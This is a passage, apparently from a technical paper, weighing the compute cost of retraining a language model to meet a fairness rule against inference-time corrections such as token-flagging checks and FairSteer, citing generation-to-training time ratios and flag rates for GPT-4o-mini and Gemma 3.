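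Measured times suggest that extra training breaks even earlier still. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a whole training step took only 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as generating its answers. If generating text for users takes as long per token, a method that doubles generation time would add as much time as an extra training run of that kind after fewer than two served tokens per training token. A critic and a learned reward model would raise this figure somewhat, as would serving software that generates text more efficiently than the training system.

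The doubling is realistic for some methods. Raheem reports that generation with the quick check that lets harmless words through takes about twice the original compute, but only for models that flag few words. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words, but Gemma 3 flagged 95.5%, so for Gemma the check added work and saved almost none. FairSteer's correction takes so little compute that an extra training run to avoid it would hardly ever save compute overall.

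The calculation also assumes that the fairness rule stays the same. If a company changes the rule and retrains every month, its model has to serve ten tokens a month for each training token before retraining takes less compute than a correction that doubles the compute used for generation. A large chatbot could easily do that, but a specialised tool with a few thousand users might not.
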